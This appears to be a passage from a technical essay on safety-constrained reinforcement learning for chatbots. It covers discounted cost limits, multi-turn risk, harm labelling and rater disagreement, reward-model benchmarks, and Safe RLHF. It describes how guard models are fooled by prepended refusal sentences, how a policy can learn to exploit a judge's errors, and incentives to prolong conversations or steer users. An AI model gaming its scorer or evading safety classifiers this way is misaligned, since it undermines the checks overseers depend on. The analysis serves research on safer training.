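and passes. A policy that writes one harmful reply at turn 0 and one more at turn 50 has a cost of 1.08 and fails.

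A discounted limit is hard to interpret, so developers often start from a rate. Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, give the conversion. If the acceptable share of dangerous steps is "rate" and an episode has N steps, then

d = rate × (1 − γᴺ)/(1 − γ) ≈ rate/(1 − γ)

In their experiments with simulated robots, Ma and colleagues converted a 10% violation rate into a limit of 10, using γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.95, a limit of 1 corresponds to a rate of 5%. The policy that turns harmful at turn 59 stays within that limit, although nearly all of its replies are harmful in the long run. The conversion fails for this policy because, as Ma and colleagues state, it is valid only if violations are spread evenly over time.

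The short form also assumes that episodes are long. That was reasonable for robots with up to 1,000 steps per episode, but many conversations last ten turns or fewer. With a 5% rate and γ = 0.99, the short form gives a limit of 5, while the full formula with N = 10 gives 0.48. A policy could write harmful replies in the last five of ten turns, for a discounted total of 4.66, and still stay under the limit of 5.

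A limit on the average also doesn't keep each conversation within the limit. Ma and colleagues tested this in two simulated tasks where a robot collects bonuses and avoids obstacles, with at most 10% of its actions allowed to be dangerous. Two standard methods, each with a single multiplier, had average rates between 9.8% and 12.3%, but between 47 and 69 of every 100 test episodes went over 10%. Ma and colleagues' own method trains a network to set a separate multiplier for each starting state, which for a chatbot would be the opening prompt. With this method, only 3 and 8 episodes in 100 went over in the two tasks. It also earned less reward, in one task 7.5 against 11.0 and 12.5 for the standard methods. If no policy can make a starting state safe, its multiplier grows without bound, so the developer can at least see where the limit is unattainable.

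A discounted limit can still say something about the chance of any harm at all. Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, wanted to keep a treatment policy from ever leaving the range of cases in its data during the first H steps. They argue that, with γ close enough to 1 and H small enough, a limit of β on the discounted cost keeps the chance of a violation below β. The argument relies on later violations to make up for what the discount takes off the earlier ones, and they describe part of it as heuristic. A weaker bound needs no such help. Any violation by step H adds at least γᴴ to the discounted cost, so

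P(any violation by step H) ≤ d/γᴴ

With d = 0.01 and H = 40, the upper bound on the probability of unsafe text is 1.5% at γ = 0.99 and 7.8% at γ = 0.95. With a discount factor of 0.999 per token and 10,000 tokens, the bound is above 1, so it guarantees nothing.

### How per-turn safety compounds

While the discount makes late turns count for less, the chance that something has gone wrong by then keeps growing. Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, work with p, the lowest probability, over all safe points in a conversation and all permitted user messages, that the next turn is safe too. The chance of staying safe for k turns is then at least pᵏ. For p = 0.95:

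| Turns | Chance that every turn is safe |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.36 |
| 50 | 0.08 |

A policy with a 5% chance of writing a harmful reply on every turn has a discounted cost of exactly 1 at γ = 0.95, so it meets the limit from the example above. If its turns are independent, it has a 92% chance of writing at least one harmful reply in a fifty-turn conversation.

The value of p must hold after every safe conversation history. If 95% is only the average safety rate at each turn, we can only guarantee that the chance of staying safe through k turns is at least 1 − 0.05k. This lower bound is 50% after ten turns and zero after twenty.

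Liu and colleagues prove that pᵏ is the exact probability of staying safe for a system without memory, where turns are independent. A better bound requires an assumption about how turns are related. Their main proposal, safety persistence, assumes that from any safe state, with probability at least β, the next state is safe and keeps a set fraction of the current state's distance from the unsafe region. They conclude that the chance of staying safe is at least βᵏ. This bound never improves on pᵏ, because the persistence condition is stricter than staying safe alone, so its worst-case probability can't exceed p. The improvement they claim when β is larger than p therefore can't occur.

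Their other proposal groups similar conversation states into modes and assumes that moves between modes are rare. In the worked example, a turn that stays within a mode is safe with probability 0.98, and a move is safe with probability 0.7. Twenty turns with three moves give 0.98¹⁷ × 0.7³ = 0.24, compared with 0.9²⁰ = 0.12 for the plain product. This improvement looks doubtful for much the same reason. If every state in every mode has at least a 98% chance of staying safe and in its mode, then p is at least 0.98 everywhere, and the plain product gives at least 0.67.

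Assuming that risk falls with each safe turn does help. If the chance of harm is 5% at the first turn and halves after every safe turn, the chance of never writing a harmful reply is about 90%, however long the conversation lasts. Real conversations may not follow this pattern. Users who try to break a model's safety training often build up to the request over several turns, in which case risk rises with each safe turn.

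### Objectives with different discounts

A developer might want a long horizon for safety and a short one for pleasing the user. A constrained problem allows this, and the definition Ma and colleagues use has separate discounts for reward and cost. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, by Silviu Pitis, shows that a single reward that depends only on the latest step cannot consistently combine objectives with different discounts.

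The paper's example is about procrastination. At each step an agent plays or works. Play earns 0.5, with a discount of 0.5. Work earns 0.3, with a discount of 0.9. Adding up the two discounted returns gives these values:

| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play once and then work forever. But at the next step the agent faces the same situation, so the best plan is again to play once and then work. The agent puts off work every time and ends up with "always play", the worst plan in the table. A chatbot could put off an uncomfortable subject in the same way. If the best plan at every turn is to reassure the user now and raise the subject next turn, the chatbot never raises it.

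Pitis proves that this is a general problem. The theorem assumes the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and two more conditions. Dynamic consistency requires that the agent's preferences today about tomorrow's options match the preferences it will have tomorrow. Pareto indifference requires that two options equally good for every objective be equally good overall. Together with some technical conditions, these assumptions rule out any Markov reward that combines objectives whose discounts may differ.

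The proof has a simple core. By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, the combined value has to be a weighted sum of the separate values, with the same weights, w₁ and w₂, everywhere. After one step the first objective has shrunk by γ₁ and the second by γ₂, but a single reward has only one discount, γ, for both. Keeping the weights fixed would require

w₁γ₁ = w₁γ and w₂γ₂ = w₂γ

and so γ₁ = γ₂. If the discounts are equal, the problem disappears.

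The problem also disappears if the weights can depend on history, so that each objective's weight is multiplied by its own discount after each step. Once the procrastinator has played, the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Playing again is then worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68, while working forever is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, so the procrastinator starts working. This requires one extra number per objective, which adds little work for a scorer that already reads the transcript.

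The repair makes the agent stick to its original plan, even if that plan was bad. Suppose a developer discounts helpfulness at 0.99 per turn and harm at 0.90. By turn 40, the history-dependent weights have reduced the weight of harm relative to helpfulness to about 2% of its starting value. Pitis acknowledges that full consistency lets the preferences at the first step determine everything that follows. As a compromise, he proposes historical discounting, which moves the weights part of the way back towards their starting values at each step. He leaves open how to choose the combined discount, which he regards as a question about values.

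### Why not set the discount factor to 1?

Much of the case for discounting is practical. Many algorithms estimate future return, called the value, by repeatedly correcting the estimate against the reward plus γ times the value of the next step. Each full round of corrections multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Cutting the error to a tenth can take about 45 rounds at γ = 0.95 and 2,300 at γ = 0.999, and at γ = 1 the error may not be guaranteed to shrink. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026), a paper on driving, introduces a discount for this reason and notes that the discounted equation approaches the original one as γ approaches 1.

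A high γ also adds noise to credit assignment, the task of working out which reply deserves the credit or blame for a later score. Suppose that each turn's score has independent random error of size s. Over forty turns, the error in the total is 6.3s at γ = 1 and 3.2s at γ = 0.95, so detecting an effect on the first turn's own score takes about four times as many conversations without the discount. But the discount makes an effect on the last turn harder to detect. It halves the noise but cuts the effect to 13.5% of its size, so the signal-to-noise ratio for a late harm is only about a quarter of what it would be at γ = 1.

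Another, less technical objection to counting later turns is that it rewards the policy for changing what the user does next. Suppose every pleasant turn earns 0.05. At γ = 1, a model that solves the user's problem in ten turns earns 0.5, while one that keeps the user talking for forty earns 2. At γ = 0.95 the totals are 0.40 and 0.87, so the incentive to drag out the conversation is weaker. It disappears if only the current turn counts.

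A cost has a similar effect. If a judge finds harm mostly in conversations about self-harm, a policy can lower its future cost by discouraging distressed users from raising the subject, which would look like an improvement in the scores. Counting only the current reply removes the incentive to steer users this way, but also the incentive to head off trouble. Discounting can't separate the two because in both cases an early reply changes what the user says later.

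### Other ways to add up a conversation

A developer who worries about harm late in a conversation can drop the discount or change the quantity that training sums. The table below shows the scores of three fifty-turn conversations under several objectives, with turns numbered 0 to 49. Each harmful reply carries a penalty of 1. Lower scores are better in every row except the last.

| Objective | Harm at turn 0 only | Harm at turn 40 only | Harm at turns 40 to 49 |
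|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum, γ = 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 1.03 |
| Undiscounted sum | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Average per turn | 2% | 2% | 20% |
| Worst turn | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reach-avoid value | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the discounted sum, ten harmful replies at the end cost about as much as one at the start.

The simplest alternative is an undiscounted sum of rewards over a finite episode. It weights every turn in the episode equally and ignores everything after the end. If training conversations stop at turn 20, a harm at turn 21 has no weight, which is a sharper drop than any discount produces.

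The average cost per turn reflects the harm from a policy that turns harmful at turn 59, because its long-run average in an endless conversation is 100%. But it misses early harm, since a policy that is harmful for the first hundred turns and safe forever after has a long-run average of zero. In finite conversations, the average also dilutes a single harmful turn, which counts as 20% of a five-turn conversation and 2% of a fifty-turn one. One fix is to treat failure as permanent, so that every turn after the first harmful one counts as a failure too. The long-run average then equals the probability of ever failing. *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* (2026) describes a related method from earlier work by Ávila and Junca, in which a system that enters a forbidden state can never reach its target afterwards, and the average reward measures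 the chance of reaching the target safely.

A worst-turn cost takes the maximum over turns instead of the sum, so a hundred slightly tactless replies no longer add up to a dangerous one. With the transcript as the state, a developer can implement it by giving each reply a cost equal to the amount, if any, by which it exceeds the worst reply so far. At γ = 1 these costs add up to the maximum. However, after one very harmful reply, further replies up to the same level of harm add no cost.

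Engineers who work on collision avoidance have long used objectives of this kind, and discounting has caused problems for them too. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) measures a safety margin at each step, multiplies it by a power of the discount and takes the smallest result. On a path that stays safe forever, the discounted margin shrinks towards zero, so every safe starting point has a value of exactly 0, however close it is to danger. A failure at step 200 with a margin of −1 has a value of −0.00004 at γ = 0.95, so an estimate would have to be extremely accurate to distinguish this failure from permanent safety. The paper therefore uses γ = 1 when the only task is to avoid failure.

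Reach-avoid problems add a target that the system has to reach without entering a failure state on the way. For a chatbot, the target could be the end of the conversation with the user's question answered. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a version in which the value accounts for the worst step before the target, and its sign shows whether the system met the reach-avoid condition. The recursive equations for learning such values usually need a discount to converge. *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function* (2024) says that earlier methods added the discount to an approximation of the problem, and presents a value function with the discount built in.

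*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) uses an especially simple value function for robots. If the robot reaches the target safely in N steps, the value is βᴺ, where β is the discount factor. If it fails first or never arrives, the value is 0. For any β between 0 and 1, a slower success is worth less, but the value is positive exactly when the robot succeeds. In a conversation scored this way, a harm at turn 40 would reduce the value to 0, just as a harm at turn 0 would.

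Yun and colleagues' result is for a predictable system, where a given policy either succeeds from a given start or doesn't. Language models and their users are random, so the value becomes an average. *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* (2024) defines it for random systems as the expected discount at the moment of first arrival, counting only paths that avoid the bad states. Almost any chatbot finishes some conversations safely, so a positive value is only weak evidence that a policy is safe. A less safe policy can also have a higher value if it finishes sooner. At β = 0.95, a policy that finishes in five turns and is safe 90% of the time has a value of 0.9 × 0.95⁵ = 0.70, while a policy that takes ten turns and is always safe has a value of 0.60. The safer policy has the higher value only if β is above about 0.98. The objective also favours ending conversations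 quickly, and it doesn't suit a companion chatbot whose conversations have no natural end.

Yun and colleagues used the reach-avoid value to train a backup policy for their robots, then added a layer that replaces any risky action with the closest one from which the backup can still recover. The value alone didn't make the robots safe. When they removed the layer from a trained quadrotor, safety fell from 100% to 0%. The layer relies on equations for how the quadrotor moves, and nobody has comparable equations for how a user behaves.

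### What training on single replies leaves out

In the standard set-up for chatbots, each episode is one reply and γ is normally 1, so there is no discount across turns to choose. GRPO also in effect uses a γ of 1 within the reply, because all the tokens share one advantage. Ma and colleagues used a γ of 0.99 for both reward and cost, but for simulated robots. Companies that have not published their full recipes may do something else.

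In a one-reply episode, even a γ of 1, which means no discounting, applies only to the tokens of that reply. The next user message lies outside the episode, so the discount factor between turns is in effect 0. In the example of the dangerous belief, the reply at turn 0 earns 0.05 for going along and 0 for disagreeing. At γ = 0.95, a penalty above 6.8 at turn 40 would have reversed that preference. With one-reply episodes, no later penalty can reverse it, because the penalty never enters the return for turn 0.

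Long transcripts in the training set can teach the policy to reply safely at turn 40, but not to avoid the earlier replies that led to that point. Those replies are fixed text, often from another model or an older version of the policy, and training doesn't make any of them less likely.

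## Labelling studies: turning harm into a score

The calculations so far took each reply's harm score as given, but these scores usually start as labels from people or language models. Two careful labelers can disagree about a reply without either making a mistake, because the word "harmful" is imprecise.

### What a label describes

The question of which cleaning products are dangerous together is dual-use, meaning the same facts can serve a good purpose or a bad one. A chemistry student might send it, or someone who wants to poison a flatmate. If their messages are identical, the policy can't answer one and refuse the other.

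A label could describe the intent behind the request. *MME-Safety* (2026), a benchmark for models that take images as well as text, scores the severity of that intent from 0 to 10 and gives disguised versions of a request the same score as the plain version. This works for sorting test questions but not as a reward, because a refusal and a full recipe written in reply to the same request would get the same score, so every reply in a GRPO group would have an advantage of zero.

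Labelling a reply by its effect avoids this problem, but the labeller has to assume something about who is reading it. Suppose one in ten thousand people who send a request wants to hurt somebody. A labeller who pictures the typical sender calls the full answer safe because harm is unlikely, while one who pictures the worst sender calls it unsafe because the harm would be serious.

The labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, a large dataset of questions and answers, depend mainly on the reply, so a harmful question with a harmless answer can count as safe. *CourtGuard* (2026) reports that some of these labels flipped under a stricter rule about enabling harm. Most of the flipped labels were for borderline replies that stated risky facts in a neutral tone, much like the full answer about cleaning products.

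In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) found that some raters marked a conversation unsafe because the user had said something harmful, even when the model responded safely. A reward model trained on such labels would penalize good refusals.

Early projects mostly let labelers decide what counted as harmful. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues deliberately didn't define "harmful". Crowdworkers tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful of two replies at each turn. About 50 of the 324 workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks, so a few dozen people's ideas of harm strongly influenced the data. Ganguli and colleagues also asked how harmful and how actionable the replies were, but saw no clear signal in those ratings and didn't report them.

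### How much raters disagree

Most labelling projects use three to five raters per conversation, too few to tell carelessness from a real difference of opinion. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 raters in the United States judge the last chatbot reply in each of 350 conversations. People had tried to provoke the chatbot in these conversations, which had at most five turns, and the raters could see the earlier turns. Aroyo and colleagues dropped 19 raters for poor work, which left 104 ratings per conversation. Just over 60% of the ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

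Each rater answered 16 questions about possible harms, and a single "yes" made the overall rating unsafe. This rule magnifies small errors. If a rater wrongly answered "yes" to each question 2% of the time, and the errors were independent, 28% of harmless replies would be rated unsafe.

Safety experts labelled the same conversations and disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of them. In 30% of the conversations, the experts chose unsafe and the crowd chose safe; the reverse happened in 4%. These rates don't apply to ordinary chat, because Aroyo and colleagues chose the conversations so that about half already had an unsafe label. But a reward based on the crowd's majority would have scored as safe many replies that the experts considered unsafe.

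Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, measured agreement in DICES with Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Given how often each answer appears in DICES, two raters answering at random would disagree about 52% of the time, so an alpha of 0.2 means that two actual raters disagree about 42% of the time. Within age groups, alpha was between 0.17 and 0.19. Age and gender alone made no significant difference to agreement, but combinations of race and gender did.

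| Group | Raters | Alpha within the group |
|---|---|---|
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 |
| White men | 9 | 0.218 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 |

The groups are tiny, and none of these four alphas remains significant after correction for the number of tests. Prabhakaran and colleagues also suspect that alpha is low here partly because it overcorrects for the larger share of safe ratings and partly because the large number of raters creates so many pairs. The second reason is doubtful because alpha averages over pairs, so adding more raters of the same kind shouldn't lower it.

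Alpha measures how much the members of a group agree with each other, not how strict they are. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a difference in strictness. A user suggests looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Of the 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe and 35 called it safe. Among the 23 Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. In a larger analysis of 252 raters and 1,340 conversations, Homan and colleagues found no clear effect of race or gender alone, but they estimated that East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to rate a conversation unsafe, and that South Asian women were more likely than White raters to report a concern.

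Using language models as labelers doesn't eliminate disagreement. Oesterling and colleagues had five models label replies about drugs and weapons, and each pair disagreed on 10% to 20% of the replies.

### What averaging removes

Projects usually combine the labels by taking the majority or the average. A majority label doesn't show how close the vote was. If a project had picked three of the 104 raters at random for the lynching conversation, the label would have depended on which three it picked, with a 37% chance of no majority for "unsafe".

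An average harm score doesn't show how much raters disagreed. A score of 0.6 could mean that everyone finds a reply fairly harmful, or that 60% find it appalling and the rest see nothing wrong. Reward models trained on comparisons have the same problem, because their scores reflect how many raters prefer a reply and not how strongly, so a harm that raters sharply disagree about looks like a mild one.

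Both methods also drop the information about who objected. Oesterling and colleagues fitted a simple model to each demographic group's majority label and compared it with a model of the overall majority. Most groups had rules that picked out replies the group called unsafe but the overall majority called safe. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot kindly changed the subject to Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to find this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it.

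*PluriHarms* (2026) describes a growing view that disagreement among raters should be kept as information rather than averaged out as noise. This view seems most persuasive when the raters are experts. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) attributes the disagreement it documents among mental health experts to their clinical frameworks and norms. If one clinician wants an immediate referral and another wants the chatbot to keep listening, averaging their scores may favour a compromise that neither would defend.

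Keeping every objection also has a drawback. Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the rules of underrepresented groups to the majority's model, so that it flags anything any group finds harmful. The added rules can only make a reply count as less safe, so each one would push a policy trained on the result further towards over-refusal.

### Would a precise specification help?

A developer might reply that a safety specification should prevent much of this disagreement if it says exactly what counts as unsafe and gives examples.

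Oesterling and colleagues' analysis supports this in part. They fitted a short list of rules to each DICES rater's labels and compared each list with one fitted to the expert labels. Some raters had misunderstood the task and judged the whole exchange, a mistake that better instructions might prevent. Others thought changing the subject was an inadequate response to a harmful remark, or that a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic was unsafe. The instructions didn't clearly settle either point. The rules are only approximate, though. In tests on other datasets, rules of this kind reproduced between 71% and 91% of the labels.

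*Safe RLHF* (2023) offers some evidence that crowdworkers agree more when asked a narrower question. When they gave a single overall preference between two replies, they agreed 61.65% of the time. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. Random choices would agree 50% of the time, so this is a real gain, but the workers still disagreed on about a third of the safety comparisons.

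Even the basic safe-or-harmful label is unstable on borderline cases. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) describes relabelling prompts that a strong safety classifier had got wrong. The new annotators' label differed from the original for 27.5% of these prompts. Their agreement with one another was a kappa of 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, as with alpha. Most of their disagreements were between neighbouring grades on a four-point scale, where a sharper definition could plausibly help.

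But making the definition sharper means choosing how to label disputed cases. Even if each were applied with perfect consistency, the standard behind the PKU-SafeRLHF labels and the stricter rule in *CourtGuard* would give opposite labels to a neutral explanation of dangerous gases. With a precise definition, the person who writes it makes that choice instead of the raters. That makes the reward more consistent and easier to criticize, but agreement among raters who follow the same rule is not evidence that the rule is right.

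### Binary, graded and probability labels

A binary label is the easiest to collect, but it doesn't distinguish an insult from a poison recipe. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) adds three levels of severity. Minor harm is short-lived, affects individuals and needs no outside help. Moderate harm usually breaks the law, may hurt individuals severely or groups to a limited extent, and requires help from the authorities or professionals. Severe harm often targets groups, lasts a long time and takes national or international resources to repair.

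Severity scales can rate the same harm differently. A recipe that kills one person fits the moderate level of *PKU-SafeRLHF*, which covers severe harm to an individual. *MME-Safety* places anything lethal in its top band, from 7 to 10.

The levels also have an order but no distances. Numbering them 1, 2 and 3 would imply that three insults are as bad as one mass poisoning. Suppose that one reply has a 90% chance of being a minor harm and another has a 5% chance of being a severe one. Which reply gets the higher harm score depends on the kind of label:

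| Harm score | 90% chance of minor harm | 5% chance of severe harm |
|---|---|---|
| Binary, unsafe above 50% | 1 | 0 |
| Probability of any harm | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Expected level, severe = 3 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| Expected level, severe = 1,000 | 0.90 | 50 |

Only the last row penalizes the second reply more, and someone had to choose the 1,000.

Finer grades are useful only if the grader can apply them. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a language model graded the harm in 100 counselling dialogues from 1 to 5, with 2 or more counting as harmful, and two experts judged each dialogue harmful or not. The model agreed with the experts 77.9% to 86.8% of the time, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.327 to 0.387. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced roughly 64% to 80% agreement, probably because most of the dialogues were harmful. If so, a grader that called nearly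 everything harmful would also have had high raw agreement.

Probability labels give GRPO the small differences between replies that binary labels remove, but it isn't always clear what the probability means. It might be the share of raters who call a reply unsafe, the judge's confidence in its own label, or a forecast of actual harm. A reply that 40% of raters object to doesn't necessarily have a 40% chance of hurting someone. Lee and colleagues' judge, Jev, outputs a number worded as a forecast. Developers seldom learn what a user did with an answer, so in practice they can only check such a number against other labels.

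### What a reward-model benchmark can show

Once a reward model has learned from labels, researchers can test it on replies it hasn't seen. In *RMB*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) built such a test from real users' prompts, covering 37 kinds of situation for helpfulness and 12 for harmlessness. They collected replies from 14 language models and had GPT-4 score each one on a five-point scale. They then made more than 18,000 pairs of replies to the same prompt with different scores, leaving out pairs with a gap of 2.5 points or more as too easy.

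A reward model passes an item if it gives the higher score to the reply that GPT-4 scored higher. In a harder version, called best-of-N, it must score one good reply above each of several worse ones. Some harmlessness items pair two harmless replies, one of which handles the request better, so a model can't pass just by detecting refusals.

Zhou and colleagues found a correlation of −0.57 between the helpfulness and harmlessness rankings of the ten best reward models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, ranked first of 19 on both helpfulness tests but twelfth on the harder harmlessness test. They conclude that it is hard for a reward model to be good at both.

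The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. With only ten models, a correlation at least that far from zero would arise by chance about 9% of the time. Picking the ten best models overall also encourages a negative correlation, because a model that is mediocre on one goal makes the list only if it is strong on the other. Across all 19 models, the correlation in the published scores is about +0.67. Bad reward models were bad at both goals, and the tension between the goals appears only among the good ones. Part of that tension arises because chat models acting as judges sometimes gave neutral verdicts on harmful material due to their own safety training.

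The low absolute scores are more worrying for a developer. GPT-4o, the best model on harmlessness, passed only 68% of the harder items. Results also varied a lot by subject. On sexual content, some models scored above 70% and others below chance, and all were weak on privacy. Models newer than these, which date from 2024, may do better. Human annotators agreed with GPT-4's choices on only 78% of the harmlessness pairs they checked, so the answer key also has limits.

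### Refusal wording as a sign of safety

A reward model or judge can also agree with most labels for the wrong reason. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, studied guard models, classifiers that filter a chatbot's inputs and outputs. In one of the two training datasets they examined, WildGuardMix, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts were labelled "unharmful". In the other, only 114 of 19,750 refusals were labelled "harmful". A guard trained on this data could learn to treat a response that opens with an apology as safe, whatever comes after it.

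To test this, Feng and colleagues took 282 harmful replies and added a refusal sentence, such as "I apologize, but I cannot fulfill your request", without changing anything else. They tried three refusal sentences and three unrelated ones (for instance, that the capital of France is Paris) on nine guards from six families. For each set of three, they measured the share of harmful replies for which at least one sentence changed the verdict from harmful to unharmful. For WildGuard-7B, trained on WildGuardMix, this share was 37.72% with refusal sentences at the start of the reply and 0.71% with unrelated ones. The guard had caught only 67.38% of the harmful replies before the sentences were added, so the refusal sentences changed its verdict on more than half of the replies it had caught.

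The effect grew as the refusal became more complete. "I cannot" flipped 4.63% of verdicts, and "I cannot fulfill your request" flipped 21.35%. Two guards trained on data with more varied safe replies, such as explanations and offers of other help, flipped about 5% of their verdicts, close to their rates for unrelated sentences. This suggests the training data matters, though the guards also differ in other ways.

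Feng and colleagues' remedy doesn't require retraining. They used 300 examples of the error to find the attention heads and neurons that produce it, then switched those components off permanently. This reduced the average error rate across seven guards from 16.39% to 3.44% and barely changed their accuracy on ordinary replies. It also worked when the refusal sentence came in the middle or at the end of a reply, although the search hadn't used such examples. One small guard still had an error rate of 11.70%.

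### Why the error matters more in a reward

In a filter, the harm from this error depends on how often harmful replies happen to contain an apology. If one reply in a thousand contains one, the filter makes the mistake at most once in a thousand replies, unless an attacker asks for the apology.

When the judge's score is used as a reward, the same mistake changes what the model learns to write. If an opening apology leads the judge to give the full answer about cleaning products a safety score of 1, that answer's average score rises from 0.6 to 0.95. The dangerous answer now beats the partial answer, at 0.8, and the honest refusal, at 0.5. With 256 replies per training step, as in Lee and colleagues' experiments, a kind of reply that appears once in a thousand turns up about every four steps. Each time, it is likely to have the highest reward in its group, so training makes it more common.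 Feng and colleagues' repair would help against the wordings they tested, but the model can happen upon others during training.

A labelling study can't measure this, because it tests the scorer on a fixed set of replies. Zhou and colleagues went further by checking their benchmark against the quality of replies that reward models selected, but each model only chose the best of five. The researchers avoided full reinforcement learning because it is slow and unstable.

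Suppose a judge wrongly passes 1% of the harmful replies in a test set. If the policy writes only harmful replies to some prompt, and training samples them in groups of eight, about 8% of the groups will contain at least one reply that the judge passes. Training then favours whatever made that reply different. By the end of training, most of the policy's harmful replies could be of the kind that the judge passes, even though its error rate on the original test set would still be 1%.

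## Training experiments: one combined score or a separate cost

A developer who has labels for both helpfulness and harm can train one reward model on all of them, or train a separate cost model for harm and set a limit on the cost.

### One reward model for both goals

Bai and colleagues trained one reward model on both helpfulness and harmfulness labels. Some of their crowdworkers asked for help and picked the more helpful of two replies at each turn, while others tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful one. The workers also recorded how strongly they preferred their choice. Bai and colleagues dropped the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally, so a label marking a reply as slightly ruder counted as much as one marking a reply as far more dangerous.

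They collected the comparisons in three batches, and harm made up a smaller share each time.

| Model that wrote the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Original assistant, best of several tries | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Policies retrained about once a week | 22,000 | 0 |

A simplified case shows why the mix of data might matter. Suppose a reward model can't distinguish dangerous requests from ordinary ones, and that people always prefer the answer in the helpfulness data and the refusal in the harmlessness data. The Bradley-Terry loss then produces the same score gap between answering and refusing for every request, whether it is for a cake recipe or a poison recipe. The gap depends only on the proportions of the two kinds of data. A reward model trained on the first batch would predict that people prefer the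 answer 51% of the time. Adding the second batch would raise this to 69%, and adding the third would raise it to 73%.

A reward model that can distinguish the requests can avoid this compromise. Bai and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The larger ones did better on both kinds of data and were much less sensitive to the proportions of each. The same tension appeared in the policies, where those trained only for helpfulness were far easier to provoke into harmful responses. Policies trained for both goals were very helpful and much less harmful.

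Bai and colleagues blamed some of the remaining difficulty on how they collected the data. In the harmlessness conversations, workers picked the worse reply and continued from it. The conversations therefore got steadily worse, and many of the later comparisons were probably between a bad reply and a worse one. Such data contains few examples of a good way to handle a dangerous request. They advised other developers to have workers continue from the better reply.

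### Switching between two scores

With a single reward model, changing the balance between helpfulness and safety requires changing the data and retraining the model. Using two separate models avoids this. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) lists *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) among the projects that trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety and used the safety model as a constraint.

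A simple way to impose such a constraint is to switch between the scores. Suppose the reward is the safety score whenever that score is below 0.4, and the helpfulness score otherwise. (The 0.4 is invented, like the scores for the replies about cleaning products.) The full answer has a safety score of 0.3, so its reward is 0.3. The partial answer and the refusal get their helpfulness scores, 0.7 and 0.0. The partial answer, which is the best reply, gets the highest reward, but the dangerous full answer now gets a higher reward than the refusal.

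A developer could fix this by using the safety score for every reply to a prompt that looks risky. The refusal would then get 1.0 and the partial answer 0.9, which favours over-refusal, so the effect of the fix depends heavily on which prompts look risky. The reward also jumps at the threshold. If the safety model raised its score for the full answer from 0.39 to 0.41, the reward would go from 0.39 to 0.9.

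### How Safe RLHF builds a cost

*Safe RLHF* describes the most influential version of the separate cost. Annotators first marked each question and answer as safe or unsafe, where "safe" meant no risk in any of 14 categories, from hate speech to animal abuse. Then they ranked the replies to each prompt separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. When a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks higher on helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher on harmlessness. The annotator doesn't have to weigh one against the other, which seems to have made the work easier to do well. In spot checks, the researchers agreed with at least 90% of these labels, but with fewer than 80% of the labels from annotators who gave a single overall preference.

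The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model. The cost model learns from the harmlessness rankings and the safety marks together. Suppose reply A is more harmful than reply B, and write C for the cost and s for the safety mark, which is +1 for an unsafe reply and −1 for a safe one. With σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), the loss is

−ln σ(C(A) − C(B)) − ln σ(s_A C(A)) − ln σ(s_B C(B))

If A is unsafe with a cost of 2, and B is safe with a cost of −1, the comparison term is 0.05, the term for A is 0.13 and the term for B is 0.31. Adding 3 to both costs leaves the comparison term unchanged but raises the term for B to 2.13, because B is marked safe but now has a positive cost. The safety marks therefore fix a zero point, which an ordinary Bradley-Terry model lacks, so that a positive cost means unsafe and a negative cost means safe.

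The researchers originally wanted every reply to have a cost of at most zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so they limited the average cost instead. The limit was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two.

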